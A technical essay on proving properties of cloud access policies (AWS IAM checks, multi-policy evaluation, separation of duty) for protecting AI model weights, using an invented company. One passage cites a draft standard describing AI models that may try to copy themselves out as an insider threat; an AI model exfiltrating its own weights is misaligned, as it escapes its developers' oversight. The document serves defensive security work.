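| CheckNoPublicAccess | One resource-based policy and the type of resource | The policy doesn't grant public access | Access for particular outsiders |

All three work on the text of the policies they receive, without the other policies that may apply to the same request.

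CheckNoNewAccess is a service that checks the formula "new and not old". According to AWS's *CheckNoNewAccess*, the caller specifies whether the two documents are identity-based or resource-based policies, and the service returns PASS or FAIL with a message and a list of reasons that can identify the statement at fault. FAIL means that the new version "might allow new access", so it can be a false alarm, whereas PASS guarantees that the new version allows no new access. The service can also return an error, for example when it receives too many calls or can't process a document, and a gate that fails closed has to treat an error like a FAIL.

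AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* gives an example of a policy that lets users start and stop virtual machines that name them as the owner. The new version allows the same two actions without the owner condition, so the check fails. People can also run the check by hand while they edit a policy in AWS's web console. AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* describes this as an optional step that highlights the statement granting new access, and notes that each check for new access costs money.

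A bucket policy that lets anyone in the world read the weights passes CheckNoNewAccess when compared with itself. The check also has nothing to compare if Emeka attaches an existing identity-based policy to another role. That role now has all the access the policy grants, but no policy's text has changed.

CheckAccessNotGranted suits permissions that a policy should never contain. AWS's example checks that a policy doesn't allow anyone to stop or delete the audit log. The company could use the check to make sure that the researcher role's own policy never grants decryption with the weights key. It is less useful for the key's policy, which has to let the trainer and server roles decrypt. The check would fail every time because the list can't exempt those two roles.

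CheckNoPublicAccess covers storage buckets, encryption keys, the trust policies of roles and several other resources. In AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer Update*, it catches a message queue accidentally opened to the public. Its usefulness depends on what "public" means. D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues (2024), in *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies*, explain the definition used by a related AWS feature, Block Public Access. Under that definition, particular accounts, networks and users named in a policy are trusted, and a policy is public if it grants access beyond them. If CheckNoPublicAccess uses the same definition, it would pass a policy in which a typo gives one stranger's account access to a model's weights. It would then be a good check for photographs or customer records that someone might accidentally expose, but much too weak for model weights.

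### The last version or a fixed limit

Comparing a new version of a policy with the old one shows whether access has grown. The company also wants to know whether access stays within what it is ever willing to allow. The same formula can check this, with a fixed reference policy in place of the old version. AWS's sample reference policies are meant to be passed to CheckNoNewAccess as the "existing" document.

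A reference policy usually allows almost everything and then denies the dangerous part. AWS's example stops developers from handing a group of sensitive roles to other services, which could give those services more power than the developers have themselves. For the policy on the weights key, the company could write a reference policy with two statements:

- Allow anyone to do anything with the key.
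- Deny decryption to every principal except the trainer and server roles.

Nobody would ever put this policy in force, since it would let strangers delete the key. It serves only as a limit. A request breaks the limit if the candidate allows it and the reference refuses it, and the reference refuses only decryption by some other principal. "Candidate and not reference" therefore becomes

candidate and action = decrypt and principal ≠ trainer and principal ≠ server

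If an edit lets the researcher role decrypt with a second factor, this formula becomes satisfiable and the check fails. An edit that lets the same role read the key's description also opens new access, but it passes because the company doesn't object to that access.

A reference policy can also set the minimum access that a candidate must allow. Backes and colleagues mention availability properties, such as a requirement that a particular user be able to perform a particular action. The company could write a policy that allows only what the server role needs and check that this policy is at most as permissive as the candidate. Freya's gate would then catch an edit that takes the product offline as well as one that leaks the weights.

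It might seem that the relative check is enough if the company starts from a safe policy. Write P₀ for that policy, P₁ for the version after the first edit and so on, and A ≤ B for "A is at most as permissive as B". If every edit passes the relative check, then

Pₙ ≤ … ≤ P₂ ≤ P₁ ≤ P₀

The order is transitive, so if B allows everything A allows, and C allows everything B allows, then C allows everything A allows. Therefore Pₙ ≤ P₀ after any number of edits. If P₀ stays within the reference policy, Pₙ does too, and the invariant holds without further checks.

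Access can then only shrink, because once any version refuses a request, no later version can allow it. If Freya removes the server role by mistake at nine o'clock and tries to restore it five minutes later, the restored policy fails, because it allows requests that the nine o'clock version refuses. Replacing the server role with a new one also fails, because the two versions are incomparable. No company can work like this for long, so somebody has to approve exceptions.

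After an exception, later comparisons start from the wider policy. Suppose a manager lets the researcher role decrypt the weights for a one-week study and nobody removes the permission afterwards. Every later edit passes the relative check as long as it adds no further access, because the researcher's access is now part of the old version. These passes prove only that no access has been added since the last exception. Comparison with the reference policy would have failed on the first day, whoever approved the edit, and would fail on every later version until someone removed the permission. Its result doesn't depend on the previous version, so a mistaken approval can't change the standard for later checks.

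The company should therefore run both checks. If an edit fails the check against the reference policy, the gate blocks it. If it passes that check but opens new access, a person decides whether to allow it. The protection then depends on the reference policy, which the company should change much less often than the policies it limits, and with more people involved.

A reviewer needs to see what access an edit adds, which is hard to tell from the policy's raw text. Vatsa and colleagues built a tool that uses a text pattern to summarise the resources that the new version allows access to and the old one doesn't. In their user study, the tool raised people's accuracy in reviewing policy changes from 39% to 93% on the hardest part of the task. It first derives an exact pattern, which can be thousands of characters long, and then has a language model (Claude Sonnet 4 in their tests) shorten it.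 For access that a new version added, the short pattern matched the exact one perfectly in 298 of 340 cases, but in 25 cases the two had almost nothing in common. The tool uses the exact pattern instead when the similarity is below a threshold that the user sets.

### Counting the access an edit adds

A company with hundreds of exceptions to review might want to start with the largest. It can measure their size by counting the requests that satisfy "new and not old", rather than only checking whether any exist. Researchers call this model counting, where a model is any set of values that makes a formula true. Quacky, a tool from outside Amazon, uses model counting to measure how permissive a policy is. It translates the policy into a formula and passes the formula to a program that builds a finite automaton and counts the strings the automaton accepts.

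Infinitely many strings match `lab/*`, so the count needs a maximum length. Vatsa and colleagues, who use Quacky's translation in their own tool, count AWS strings of up to 100 printable characters. With the 95 printable ASCII characters, about 10¹⁷² names up to that length match `lab/old-logs/*`, while only one matches `lab/weights/v3`. By this measure, opening a folder that may be empty is far worse than opening the file that holds the company's model. Most of the names in the count don't belong to any real file, and a folder with a shorter name scores higher because it leaves more characters free.

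Addresses are easier to count because there is a fixed number of them. D'Antoni and colleagues needed a count for AWS's definition of "public". A large company can own a block of 2²⁴ addresses, about 16.8 million, and a policy that allows requests from the whole block isn't public in the ordinary sense. But a policy that lists hundreds of such blocks is open to much of the internet. After talking to customers, AWS set the threshold at 2²⁴ addresses. The tool sets aside the parts of the policy that are limited to trusted accounts and the like, then counts every address from which the rest allows at least one request.

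Standard SMT solvers can't count solutions directly, so the method sorts addresses into groups that the policy treats alike. In one example, a policy lets Alice in from 14.0.0.0/7 and Bob from 20.0.0.0/7, and denies everyone in 14.0.0.0/8. This produces three groups:

| Group | Addresses | Does the policy allow any request? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14.0.0.0/8 | 2²⁴ | No |
| 15.0.0.0/8 | 2²⁴ | Yes |
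| 20.0.0.0/7 | 2²⁵ | Yes |

The method needs to test only one address from each group and add up the sizes of the groups that pass. The total is 2²⁴ + 2²⁵, or about 50 million, so the policy is public. All of this fits into a single query to the solver. Because some solvers can't combine arithmetic with strings, D'Antoni and colleagues also wrote a version that works out beforehand which combinations of groups exceed the limit. On 700,000 policies that mention addresses, the method took less than three seconds in 99.999% of cases.

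Comparing the totals for two versions of a policy can miss new access, even when the counts are exact. Suppose that in her long rewrite Freya had typed the second range as 203.0.112.128/25, with a 2 in place of a 3. The policy would still allow downloads of the weights from 256 addresses, but 128 of them would be new and might belong to anybody. The totals would match, so only counting the solutions of "new and not old" would reveal the 128. Even that count wouldn't show whether the new addresses belonged to a harmless neighbour or a rival's office, or whether the policy exposed an old log or the weights.

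The similarity score in Vatsa and colleagues' tool has the same weakness, because it is a ratio of two counts. A summary can score above 0.99 and still leave out lab/weights/v3. Counts can help a reviewer decide which exceptions to look at first. For the weights, though, even one newly allowed request is unacceptable, and "new and not old" is satisfiable whenever one exists.

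## Working out access when several policies apply

The formula "new and not old" compares two versions of one document, but access can change while that document stays the same. Suppose the invented company had kept AWS's default key policy, which lets the account's identity-based policies grant decryption. The researcher role has two of these policies. The first lets it decrypt with every key in the account, because researchers need the key for their reports. The second has a single statement, which denies decryption with the weights key. Emeka deletes the second policy while tidying up because it appears to grant nothing. Any researcher on the company's network can now read the weights, although nobody has changed the bucket policy, the key policy or the policy that allows decryption.

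Comparing the deleted policy with an empty one would also have missed this. A policy that contains only a deny allows no requests, and neither does an empty policy, so the two are equivalent under the single-policy formula. An explicit deny has a different effect from an implicit one only when another policy allows the request.

Adding a person to a group can give them new access without changing any policy's text. AWS evaluates a user's own policies together with those of every group the user belongs to. If the company has a release group whose members may read and decrypt the weights, adding Dina to it lets her do the same.

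The company's stricter key policy would have blocked both changes, because it names the trainer and server roles and makes access independent of the account's other policies. A proof about a policy document is much more useful when the whole rule is in that document. The proof is still incomplete, because a key can also have grants, which are permissions kept outside the key policy. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer supported resource types for external and internal access* lists key policies and grants as separate items to analyse.

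To prove something about effective access, the solver therefore needs a formula for the combined decision of all the policies.

### Why single-policy results can't be joined

Barnett and colleagues show that translating each policy separately and joining the results with "and" and "or" fails to produce that formula when the principal and the resource belong to different accounts. In their example, a role called Ace in account 111 requests a file from a bucket called Photo in account 222. The table shows three cases, with Zelkova's answer for each policy when the principal is Ace.

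| Case | Photo's policy | Ace's own policy | Does Photo's policy allow Ace? | Does Ace's policy allow the request? | AWS's decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Allows account 111 | None | No | No | Deny |
| B | None | Allows reading Photo | No | Yes | Deny |
| C | Allows account 111 | Allows reading Photo | No | Yes | Allow |

Joining the two answers with "and" wrongly reports that Ace has no access in case C, while joining them with "or" raises a false alarm in case B. No other way of combining them can work either, because the two answers are the same in B and C but AWS's decisions differ.

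The difference between the two cases is delegation. In case C, the bucket's owner trusts account 111 as a whole, and that account's administrators have passed the access on to Ace through Ace's own policy. Ace doesn't appear in Photo's policy, so Zelkova correctly reports that it doesn't match. AWS's *Cross-account policy evaluation logic* calls the resource's account the trusting account and the principal's account the trusted account. AWS evaluates the request in both accounts and allows it only if both evaluations allow it.

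Delegation is convenient because the bucket's owner doesn't need to know who works in the other account. Many companies would sensibly move their weights into a separate account, but if the bucket's policy there names the whole research account, the research account's administrators decide which researchers get access. They can add one at any time without editing the bucket's policy. They can't grant more access than their account has, so if the bucket's owner allows only reading, nobody in the research account can write to the bucket.

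Policies within a single account can also combine in unexpected ways. A permissions boundary normally blocks any request that it doesn't mention. When a bucket policy grants the access directly, though, the result depends on how that policy names the principal:

| How the bucket policy names the principal | Does a boundary that omits the request block it? |
| --- | --- |
| By the role | Yes |
| By one session of the role | No |
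| By the user | No |
| As everyone, with a condition that the role's identifier matches | No |

These rules come from AWS's description of its enforcement code. An explicit deny in the boundary would block the request in all four rows. A boundary meant to keep a role away from the weights should therefore explicitly deny the action rather than just leave it off the list.

### Evaluating one policy under two principals

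Barnett and colleagues built a tool, IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer, that models delegation by using Zelkova's translation of the same policy more than once, with a different principal each time. For example, it checks whether the Photo bucket's policy allows the request from Ace and whether it would allow the same request from account 111.

Write I for the formula of Ace's own policy and R for the formula of the bucket's policy, with the principal in brackets. Leaving out explicit denies for the moment, the combined decision is

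allowed = I(Ace) and (R(Ace) or R(account 111))

So Ace's own policy must allow the request, and the bucket's policy must allow either Ace or Ace's account. In case C, the three parts are:

- I(Ace) = (Ace = Ace) and action = GetObject and "Photo/" is a prefix of resource
- R(Ace) = (Ace = account 111) and action = GetObject
- R(account 111) = (account 111 = account 111) and action = GetObject

R(Ace) is false because Ace and account 111 are different principals. R(account 111) reduces to "action = GetObject", so the whole formula becomes

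allowed = action = GetObject and "Photo/" is a prefix of resource

Ace can fetch any file in the bucket, which is also what AWS's engine would decide. In case A, there is no policy for Ace, so I(Ace) is false, which makes the whole formula false. In case B, both R(Ace) and R(account 111) are false because the bucket has no policy. One formula now gives the right answer in all three cases.

Explicit denies come before any of this. In the model, evaluating a single policy has three possible results (allow, implicit deny and explicit deny), while the single-policy formula has only two. If the bucket's policy explicitly denies Ace or account 111, or if Ace's own policy explicitly denies the request, the request is denied. Emeka's deletion would show up in a model like this because it removed an explicit deny.

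The tool combines the formulas before it calls a solver, and the formulas share the same unknown action, resource and context. This matters when policies have conditions. For example, the bucket's policy might allow reading only from the office's addresses, while the role's own policy allows it only from a data centre's addresses. Each formula is satisfiable on its own, so solving them separately would wrongly suggest that the role has access. The combined formula is unsatisfiable because no request can come from both places at once.

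The principal can also be an unknown. The model must then determine the principal's account and type, because delegation works differently for a user, a role and a temporary session of a role. The formula for Ace covers only users and roles, while the full model also handles longer chains of delegation.

Barnett and colleagues designed a small language for describing how the engine combines policies. Each line of the resulting model corresponds to a line of the engine, and Zelkova handles the details of the individual policies, which let the team reuse years of work on making Zelkova fast. Translating the engine's source code directly would have produced formulas that were hard for both people and solvers to analyse, because its programmers wrote it for speed. The public documentation was also unsuitable as a basis for the model, because its structure is too far from the code for anyone to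 check one against the other.

### Testing the model against the engine

A hand-written model can be wrong, so Barnett and colleagues compared three versions of the same rules: their model, the engine that makes the real decisions, and a separate program they wrote to follow AWS's public documentation. Each test gave all three versions the same policies and request, and checked whether their decisions agreed.

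The team generated combinations of policy types, and for each policy varied whether it allowed, implicitly denied or explicitly denied the principals involved. This produced about 1,500 tests, designed to exercise every path through the engine's logic for combining policies. The team did not use random policies, because most of them have nothing to do with the request and so make poor tests.

The model and the engine agreed on all of them. The documentation program got two edge cases wrong, and AWS has since changed its documentation. One of the gaps in the documentation concerned `NotPrincipal`, which makes a statement apply to everyone except the principals it lists. The documentation didn't fully explain how `NotPrincipal` in a resource-based policy interacts with permissions boundaries. It now warns customers not to use `NotPrincipal` in a deny statement for users or roles that have a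 permissions boundary.

The two gaps are a good reason to test against the engine itself. An engineer outside Amazon who had carefully built a checker from the documentation would have got both cases wrong, and running the solver longer would not have revealed the errors. The full agreement is strong evidence that the model combines policies correctly, but the tests didn't vary how each policy was written, so the result still depends on Zelkova for wildcards, addresses and missing keys.

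Another comparison used an Amazon security team's tool for auditing who can reach highly sensitive customer data, such as payment and health records. The tool had relied on a manual merge of identity-based policies and service control policies so that Zelkova could analyse them as one. On 3,819 of the tool's requests, IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer always gave the same answer as the existing method, but took about 100 milliseconds longer on average, or 1.31 times as long by the paper's figures. The team still switched to it, partly because of the conformance tests and partly because it could also account for resource-based policies.

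This agreement is weaker evidence than the conformance tests, since both methods rely on Zelkova and these requests involved only two types of policy. But the extra running time is small, and nearly every analysis finishes in under half a second, fast enough to run whenever somebody changes a policy. Amazon does something similar with its own service control policies, using another internal tool to check them before a change takes effect.

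### Internal access findings for AWS customers

IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer, an internal Amazon service, handles about two million requests a week. Working out access has been harder for people outside Amazon. *Trust Issues* (2025), a conference talk for cloud security practitioners, describes "Who can access this S3 bucket?" as a basic question that is still surprisingly hard to answer. (S3 is AWS's file storage service.) The talk's approach is to simulate what AWS allows across all the layers of policy.

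In June 2025, AWS (2025) added "internal access findings" to IAM Access Analyzer. A customer selects the resources that matter most and a zone of trust, either one account or a whole organisation. The analyzer uses automated reasoning to work out which users and roles in that zone can reach each resource. According to AWS's launch post, it repeats the analysis daily, and each finding lists the allowed actions and their conditions. The price depends on the number of resources monitored.

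AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* lists the policies the tool evaluates: identity-based and resource-based policies, service control policies, resource control policies and permissions boundaries. The list doesn't include session policies, but these can only narrow a session's access, so leaving them out should cause false alarms at worst.

The older external access findings cover principals outside the zone of trust, and they treat delegation differently. If a bucket's policy allows an outside account, the analyzer reports the whole account, because it doesn't examine the users, roles or policies in that account. Case A would therefore produce a finding for the owner of the Photo bucket, even though Ace can't read anything yet. It is right to over-report here, because the other account's administrators could later give Ace access without telling the owner.

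Together, the internal and external findings look close to what the invented company needs. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings* describes the combination as a comprehensive analysis of all possible access to a resource. For model weights, the main difficulty is which resources count. AWS lists fifteen resource types for external findings but only six for internal ones:

| Resource | External findings | Internal findings |
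| --- | --- | --- |
| Storage buckets, including directory buckets | Yes | Yes |
| Database snapshots (two types) | Yes | Yes |
| DynamoDB tables and streams | Yes | Yes |
| Encryption keys | Yes | No |
| Snapshots of virtual disks | Yes | No |
| Shared file systems | Yes | No |
| Container image repositories | Yes | No |
| Roles, stored secrets, functions, queues and notification topics | Yes | No |

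The company can monitor its bucket but not its key. The findings for the bucket would list the trainer, server and researcher roles, since all three can read from it. If Freya later let the researcher role decrypt, the role's access to the bucket would not change, although researchers could now read the weights. The company would have to analyse the key policy separately and combine the results itself.

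Copies of a model's weights are another problem. Engineers may keep them on a virtual disk, in a shared file system or inside a container image so that a server can load them. If every employee can access one of these copies, that access can't appear in internal findings.

The findings also leave out some principals. Internal findings cover users and roles but not an account's own root user. External findings currently omit AWS's own services, so a bucket policy that lets one of them read the weights wouldn't produce a finding. Some other exclusions matter less here. For example, the analyzer doesn't detect access that a customer sets up directly on a relational database, but few people would keep weights in one. When a bucket delegates to an access point (a separate endpoint with its own policy) in another account, the analyzer can't read that policy, but it reports the delegation as public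 or cross-account access.

The analysis can also end without an answer. AWS doesn't produce internal findings for an organisation with more than 70,000 users and roles. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer error findings* describes smaller failures, such as those that occur when more than 3,000 principals can reach a resource, when the analyzer lacks permission to inspect a resource, or when there is an internal error. An error can affect a single principal, so a resource's page may show ordinary findings for ten roles and an error for the eleventh. Someone who counts only the ordinary findings would wrongly conclude that only those ten roles have access. For the weights, the company should treat any error as possible access until it is resolved.

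Even an error-free analysis runs after an edit has taken effect. The company can learn from it that a researcher gained access to the bucket yesterday, which helps find old mistakes but comes too late to stop the researcher from copying the data.

### Tools on Google Cloud and Azure

Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure have tools for examining the access that results from several policies. These tools list or look up permissions, or replay past requests, but they don't prove that a property holds for every possible request.

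| Tool | What it reports | Main limitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google's Policy Analyzer | Who has which access, according to allow policies | Ignores deny policies and some other access controls |
| Google's Policy Simulator | Which past access attempts would now have a different result | Considers only attempts in the logs |
| Google's Policy Troubleshooter | Whether one principal has one permission on one resource | Checks one combination at a time |
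| Azure's Check access | The assignments that apply to one user at a resource | Doesn't test a proposed change |

Google Cloud's Policy Analyzer comes closest to AWS's internal findings. It can show who can read a given bucket, for example, and it follows allow policies down from an organisation through its folders and projects. Google Cloud notes that it leaves out deny policies and principal access boundaries, which limit the resources that a principal can reach. These omissions only cause false alarms, since both kinds of policy take access away. But the tool also leaves out the access control lists on storage buckets, which can grant access, so a file could be open to someone who doesn't appear in the results.

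The tool also omits policies outside the scope that the user chooses, so a search limited to one project misses a role granted at the organisation level. When it expands a group into individual people, it stops at 1,000 members. It can evaluate some conditions, such as those on the time of day, and marks the others as conditional. It may miss very recent edits.

Checking every assignment this way would be a proof if the list were complete and the tool applied all the rules, but the method does not cover the other access controls.

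Policy Simulator tests a change in advance. According to Google Cloud's *Policy Simulator for allow policies*, it collects the access attempts of the last 90 days, replays them under the current and proposed policies, and reports the differences. This is a good way to find out whether an edit would lock somebody out of work they do every week, but a poor way to find access that the edit newly allows. If no researcher has tried to download the weights in the last 90 days, the logs contain no such attempt, so the simulator reports no difference when an edit allows it.

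The simulation also fails if there are more than 5,000 logged attempts. It can't evaluate conditions, and it supports only a few resource types, including storage buckets but not models on Google's AI Platform. Google's simulator for deny policies replays 90 days of logs too, and according to Google Cloud, that period can end as many as ten days before the simulation.

Policy Troubleshooter combines more kinds of policy. According to Google Cloud, it examines allow policies, deny policies and principal access boundaries for a given principal, resource and permission. It suits an engineer finding out why Dina can't open a report, but proving that nobody else can read the weights would mean checking every principal in turn.

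On Azure, permissions come from role assignments, each of which gives a user, group or program a role over some set of resources. Microsoft's *What is Azure role-based access control (Azure RBAC)?* explains that a person's permissions are the sum of all their assignments, unless a deny assignment blocks the action. Groups can contain other groups, and members of the inner group get the outer group's access. If a safety team is a group inside a research group that can read the weights, anyone who joins the safety team can read them too, even though nobody has changed the research group or its role.

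Azure's Check access page lists a user's role and deny assignments at a given resource, including those inherited from higher levels. It omits assignments at lower levels, according to Microsoft's *Quickstart*. A user with no role assignments listed for a resource group could therefore still have access to a storage account inside it.

Azure's permissions suit exact analysis because the actions come from a published catalogue. Parisel (2025), in *Quantifying Azure RBAC Wildcard Overreach*, built a tool that expands a wildcard into every action it covers and removes those the role excludes. In one example, a wildcard for all of a directory service's actions, minus reading and deleting, leaves five. The tool can do this for any role because the catalogue, which had 15,481 entries in June 2025, is small enough to check entry by entry. The result shows exactly which actions a role includes but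 not who holds the role, so it covers only part of effective access.

Parisel also raises a problem that comparing versions of a policy can't solve. When Microsoft adds an action to the catalogue, an existing wildcard may start to cover it. The role then grants something new even though nobody at the company has edited a policy, joined a group or changed an assignment. A gate that runs only when somebody proposes a change would miss this.

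## Stating "no single principal can read the weights" as a checkable property

A formula for effective access helps protect the weights only if the company can say exactly what it wants to rule out. "No single principal can read the weights" could mean at least four different rules, and the invented company could satisfy one while breaking another.

### Four readings

Reading the weights takes two access decisions, one about the file and one about the key. Write fetch(p) for the combined formula of all the policies that apply when principal p asks for a weights file, and decrypt(p) for the formula when p asks to use the weights key. Then

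read(p) = fetch(p) and decrypt(p)

The two requests have separate contexts, so the solver may pick a different address for each. This can cause a false alarm if no real download would combine the two addresses, but it can't cause the check to miss any access.

| Reading | What it forbids | What the solver looks for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody reads | Any principal reading the weights | read(p) |
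| No human reads | A person reading the weights | read(p) and human(p) |
| Approved reads only | A person reading without someone else's approval | read(p) and human(p) and not approved |
| Split access | One person holding every permission that reading takes | A person who controls some p with fetch(p) and some q with decrypt(q) |

All of these rules except split access have the form "for every request, this doesn't happen", so one query is enough to decide each rule. If the query is unsatisfiable, the rule holds.

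"Nobody reads" is closest to the literal wording, but the check fails, with the trainer role as the counterexample. If the company removed that role's access, the solver would return the server role instead. A company that enforced this rule could not continue training the model or use it to answer customers.

The rule "no human reads" needs a definition of human(p), which no access policy contains. People reach the weights through roles, so human(p) has to be true of every role a person can assume. The rule currently fails because Asha and Bruno can assume the trainer role and Chen can assume the server role. The company could fix this by letting only its training and serving machines assume those two roles. If Asha shared the trainer role with the machines, her sessions would be indistinguishable from theirs in the formula, and the rule would still fail.

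Listing the principals that may read is safer than listing the ones that are human. The query then becomes

read(p) and p ≠ trainer and p ≠ server

together with a check that only the machines can assume those roles. This also catches strangers, the account's root user and any AI agent with an identity of its own, all of which a list of employees would miss. AI agents belong on the list of worries. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for defending AI developers against the most capable states, describe models that may try to copy themselves out as a distinct form of insider threat.

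Sometimes a person has to open the weights, for instance to repair a damaged file. Under "approved reads only", the company could build a small approval service that starts a session for that person and attaches two labels, `requester` and `approver`, which policies can test. Then

approved = approver exists and (approver = Emeka or approver = Freya) and approver ≠ requester

Suppose Freya writes an allow statement for Asha with the condition that the approver is not Asha. A negated condition is true when the key is missing, so Asha can read the weights without approval, and the solver returns a request from Asha with no approver. Freya then requires the approver to be Emeka or herself, and extends the statement to all staff. Now the solver returns a request in which Emeka is both requester and approver.

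Once Freya has fixed both mistakes, an "unsatisfiable" result proves that no person can read the weights without a suitable name in the approver field, but not that two independent people made the decision. Emeka might approve whatever Asha sends him, or Asha might have used his unlocked laptop. Anyone who can write the labels can also forge an approval, so the company needs another query to show that only the approval service can write them.

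### One person with both permissions

Split access is harder to express because a person can use the two permissions in separate requests, under different identities, so no single request breaks the rule. Researchers call this kind of rule static separation of duty. *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty* (Li, Bizri and Tripunitara, 2004) defines it as a requirement that at least a certain number of users cooperate to have all the permissions for a sensitive task. "Static" means that the rule depends on which permissions users hold, not on what they have done.

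In the notation of Li and colleagues, ssod⟨{p₁, …, pₙ}, k⟩ says that the task takes n permissions and at least k people. A state is safe if, for every choice of k − 1 people,

the permissions of those people, taken together, do not include all of p₁, …, pₙ

The rule for the weights is ssod⟨{fetch, decrypt}, 2⟩, so no one person may have both permissions.

This rule doesn't suit the company's main bucket. When the storage service handles the encryption, the same principal needs both permissions to download a file, so splitting them between people would leave nobody able to read it. The split works for a backup that the company encrypts itself before uploading. One person downloads the encrypted file, another gets the data key from the key service, and together they can restore the model. The rule protects the backup only until it is first restored, because either person could then keep a readable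 copy.

Suppose that the company sets up such a backup and hires a seventh employee, Gita. Leaving aside any access that the administrators could grant themselves, the permissions are:

| People | Fetch the backup | Decrypt with the backup key |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asha, Bruno, Chen | Yes | No |
| Dina, Gita | No | Yes |
| Emeka, Freya | No | No |

Members of the on-call group, currently Dina and Gita, have the right to decrypt. When Dina goes on holiday, Emeka adds Bruno to the group so that Gita has cover. No policy has changed, but Bruno can now restore the model on his own.

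A simple check catches this by collecting all the permissions each employee has through any identity or group and testing whether they include both fetch and decrypt. Li and colleagues show that the time this takes grows at most with the number of users multiplied by the combined number of roles and permissions. They also describe the gate, which starts from a safe state, works out the state each proposed change would produce, and makes the change only if that state is safe. Here the gate would refuse Emeka's change and name Bruno as the reason.

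A solver could do the same in one query, using two copies of the unknown request and a list of who controls which identity. But if the company has already worked out everyone's effective access, a short loop over the employees is enough.

### Rules that need three or more people

In an example from Li and colleagues, buying goods takes four permissions (to place the order, record the invoice, confirm the delivery and authorise the payment), and the rule requires at least three people. Alice can confirm deliveries and authorise payments, while Bob can place orders and record invoices. Each holds only two of the four permissions, so checking one person at a time finds nothing wrong, but together they can complete the task without a third person.

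Finding two people who can break the rule together requires checking every pair, and a rule that requires k people requires checking every group of k − 1. A company with 2,000 employees has about two million pairs. If the rule requires six people, there are about 265 trillion groups of five. Li and colleagues prove that the general problem is coNP-complete. A group that breaks the rule is easy to confirm once found, but no known method can always show quickly that no such group exists.

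This is less of a problem for the weights because only the permissions named in the rule matter, so people who hold the same ones are interchangeable. With two permissions, there are three kinds of people to consider (those who can only fetch, those who can only decrypt, and those who can do both), however many employees the company has. With ten permissions, there are at most 1,023 kinds. The check is hard only when the list of permissions is long and k is large.

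Wang and Li, in *Direct Static Enforcement of High-Level Security Policies*, measured how long it takes to check rules that can also specify the roles of the people involved. On a 2007 workstation, their program took 47 milliseconds for five permissions and ten users. For ten permissions and 40 users, it took almost 98 seconds to confirm that a state was safe, and about six seconds to find a violation in a similar state. Even 98 seconds might be acceptable for a check that runs only when access changes. Wang and Li also prove that a rule can't usefully require more people than the task has permissions. The task here has only two permissions, fetch and decrypt, so the company can require at most two people.

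A common shortcut is to declare two roles or groups mutually exclusive, so that nobody may belong to both. *The Authorization Policy Existence Problem* (2016) presents this as the simplest form of a static separation-of-duty constraint. Li and colleagues insist that it is only a means of enforcing separation of duty. Suppose the company makes the storage group and the on-call group mutually exclusive, and someone later gives the storage group the right to decrypt. Nobody belongs to both groups, but Asha, Bruno and Chen can each restore the model alone.

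Checking that nobody belongs to two mutually exclusive roles is easy, but Li and colleagues show that deciding whether a set of such exclusions enforces a two-person rule is coNP-complete. Tan, Davies and colleagues (2025) found a related difficulty in next-generation access control, a newer model. Real examples of mutually exclusive attributes brought their algorithm for the model's safety problem close to its worst case. For a rule with two permissions, checking each person's permissions directly is simpler and more reliable than relying on exclusions.

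### Who counts as one person

The property is much weaker than most people would expect, because one person can act as several principals. Suppose one role has permission to fetch the backup, another has permission to decrypt it, and Bruno can assume both. Each of his sessions is a separate principal, and neither has both permissions. The property holds, but Bruno can download the backup in one session and decrypt it in the next. Li and colleagues raise the same objection to constraints that stop a user from activating two roles in one session.

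The company therefore needs a list that links every identity to a person. The list comes from staff records and the sign-in system, so a solver that works on access policies can't verify it. If Bruno still has an account from his time as a contractor, the list may show him as two people with one permission each, and the check will wrongly pass. The opposite mistake, treating two people as one, can only cause a false alarm. Shared accounts also break the link between an identity and one person. In its report on securing model weights, RAND (2024) forbids account sharing even at the lowest of five security levels.

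Another problem is that a person can use two conflicting permissions at different times without ever holding both at once. In an example from Li and colleagues, Bob has permission to order goods and places an order. The company then replaces that permission with one to authorise payments, and he authorises payment for his own order.

The same could happen with the backup. Asha downloads the encrypted file on Monday, while she belongs to the storage group. On Tuesday the company removes her from that group and adds her to the on-call group. Every state satisfies the split-access rule, so a gate that checks each state would approve both changes, but Asha can now decrypt the file she saved on Monday. The company could prevent this by encrypting the backup with a new key and destroying the old one before she moves. Alternatively, the gate could treat her as still holding the fetch permission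 until the old key is destroyed. This makes her past access part of the state, so the ordinary check would catch the violation.

### What counts as reading

Fetching a file and decrypting it is only one way to get the weights. Someone could also open one of the copies on disks or in container images, or log in to a machine that answers customers' queries, which has the weights loaded in readable form. A better definition is

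obtain(p) = read(p) or snapshot(p) or image(p) or login(p) or …

snapshot(p) means p can copy a disk holding the weights and open the copy, image(p) means p can download a container image with the weights inside, and login(p) means p can open a session on a machine that has loaded them. Each predicate needs its own policies and its own formula. If Chen can log in to the serving machine, he doesn't need permission to use the key, because the machine has already decrypted the weights.

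The company has to put every copy on this list, and some routes to the weights involve no access policy. RAND warns that defending one system well doesn't protect the weights if a less secure copy exists elsewhere. At its third security level (SL3), which covers criminal groups and insiders, employees can't make extra copies, and the weights stay in a few centrally managed places. Limiting copies this way would also make the formula shorter and easier to trust.

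Some actions can reveal the weights even though an access policy might list them as permission to run a job. RAND gives the example of an interface that returns one weight at a time, which an engineer can call repeatedly until they have the whole model. RAND notes that an interface can also reveal the weights if it lets engineers run the model with a loss function of their choice (the formula that scores its output during training).

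Thiergart and colleagues describe a similar problem in the chips that run AI models, where someone could get data out by combining operations that are each authorised. A solver can prove who may call an interface, but engineers have to judge whether using it amounts to reading the weights.

### Ruling out the empty solution

Deleting every allow statement would satisfy all four rules. Wang and Li similarly note that an access state with no permissions satisfies any separation-of-duty policy. They therefore count a policy as satisfiable only if some state meets it and still lets at least one group of people do the task.

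Every secrecy rule for the weights therefore needs an availability rule too. For the main bucket, this can be the minimum-access check that protects the server role, applied to all the policies together. The check has to cover every normal request, meaning any request for the current weights file from the company's own network. If the gate checked only whether the server role could ever read the weights, a policy that allowed it to read them only on Sundays would pass.

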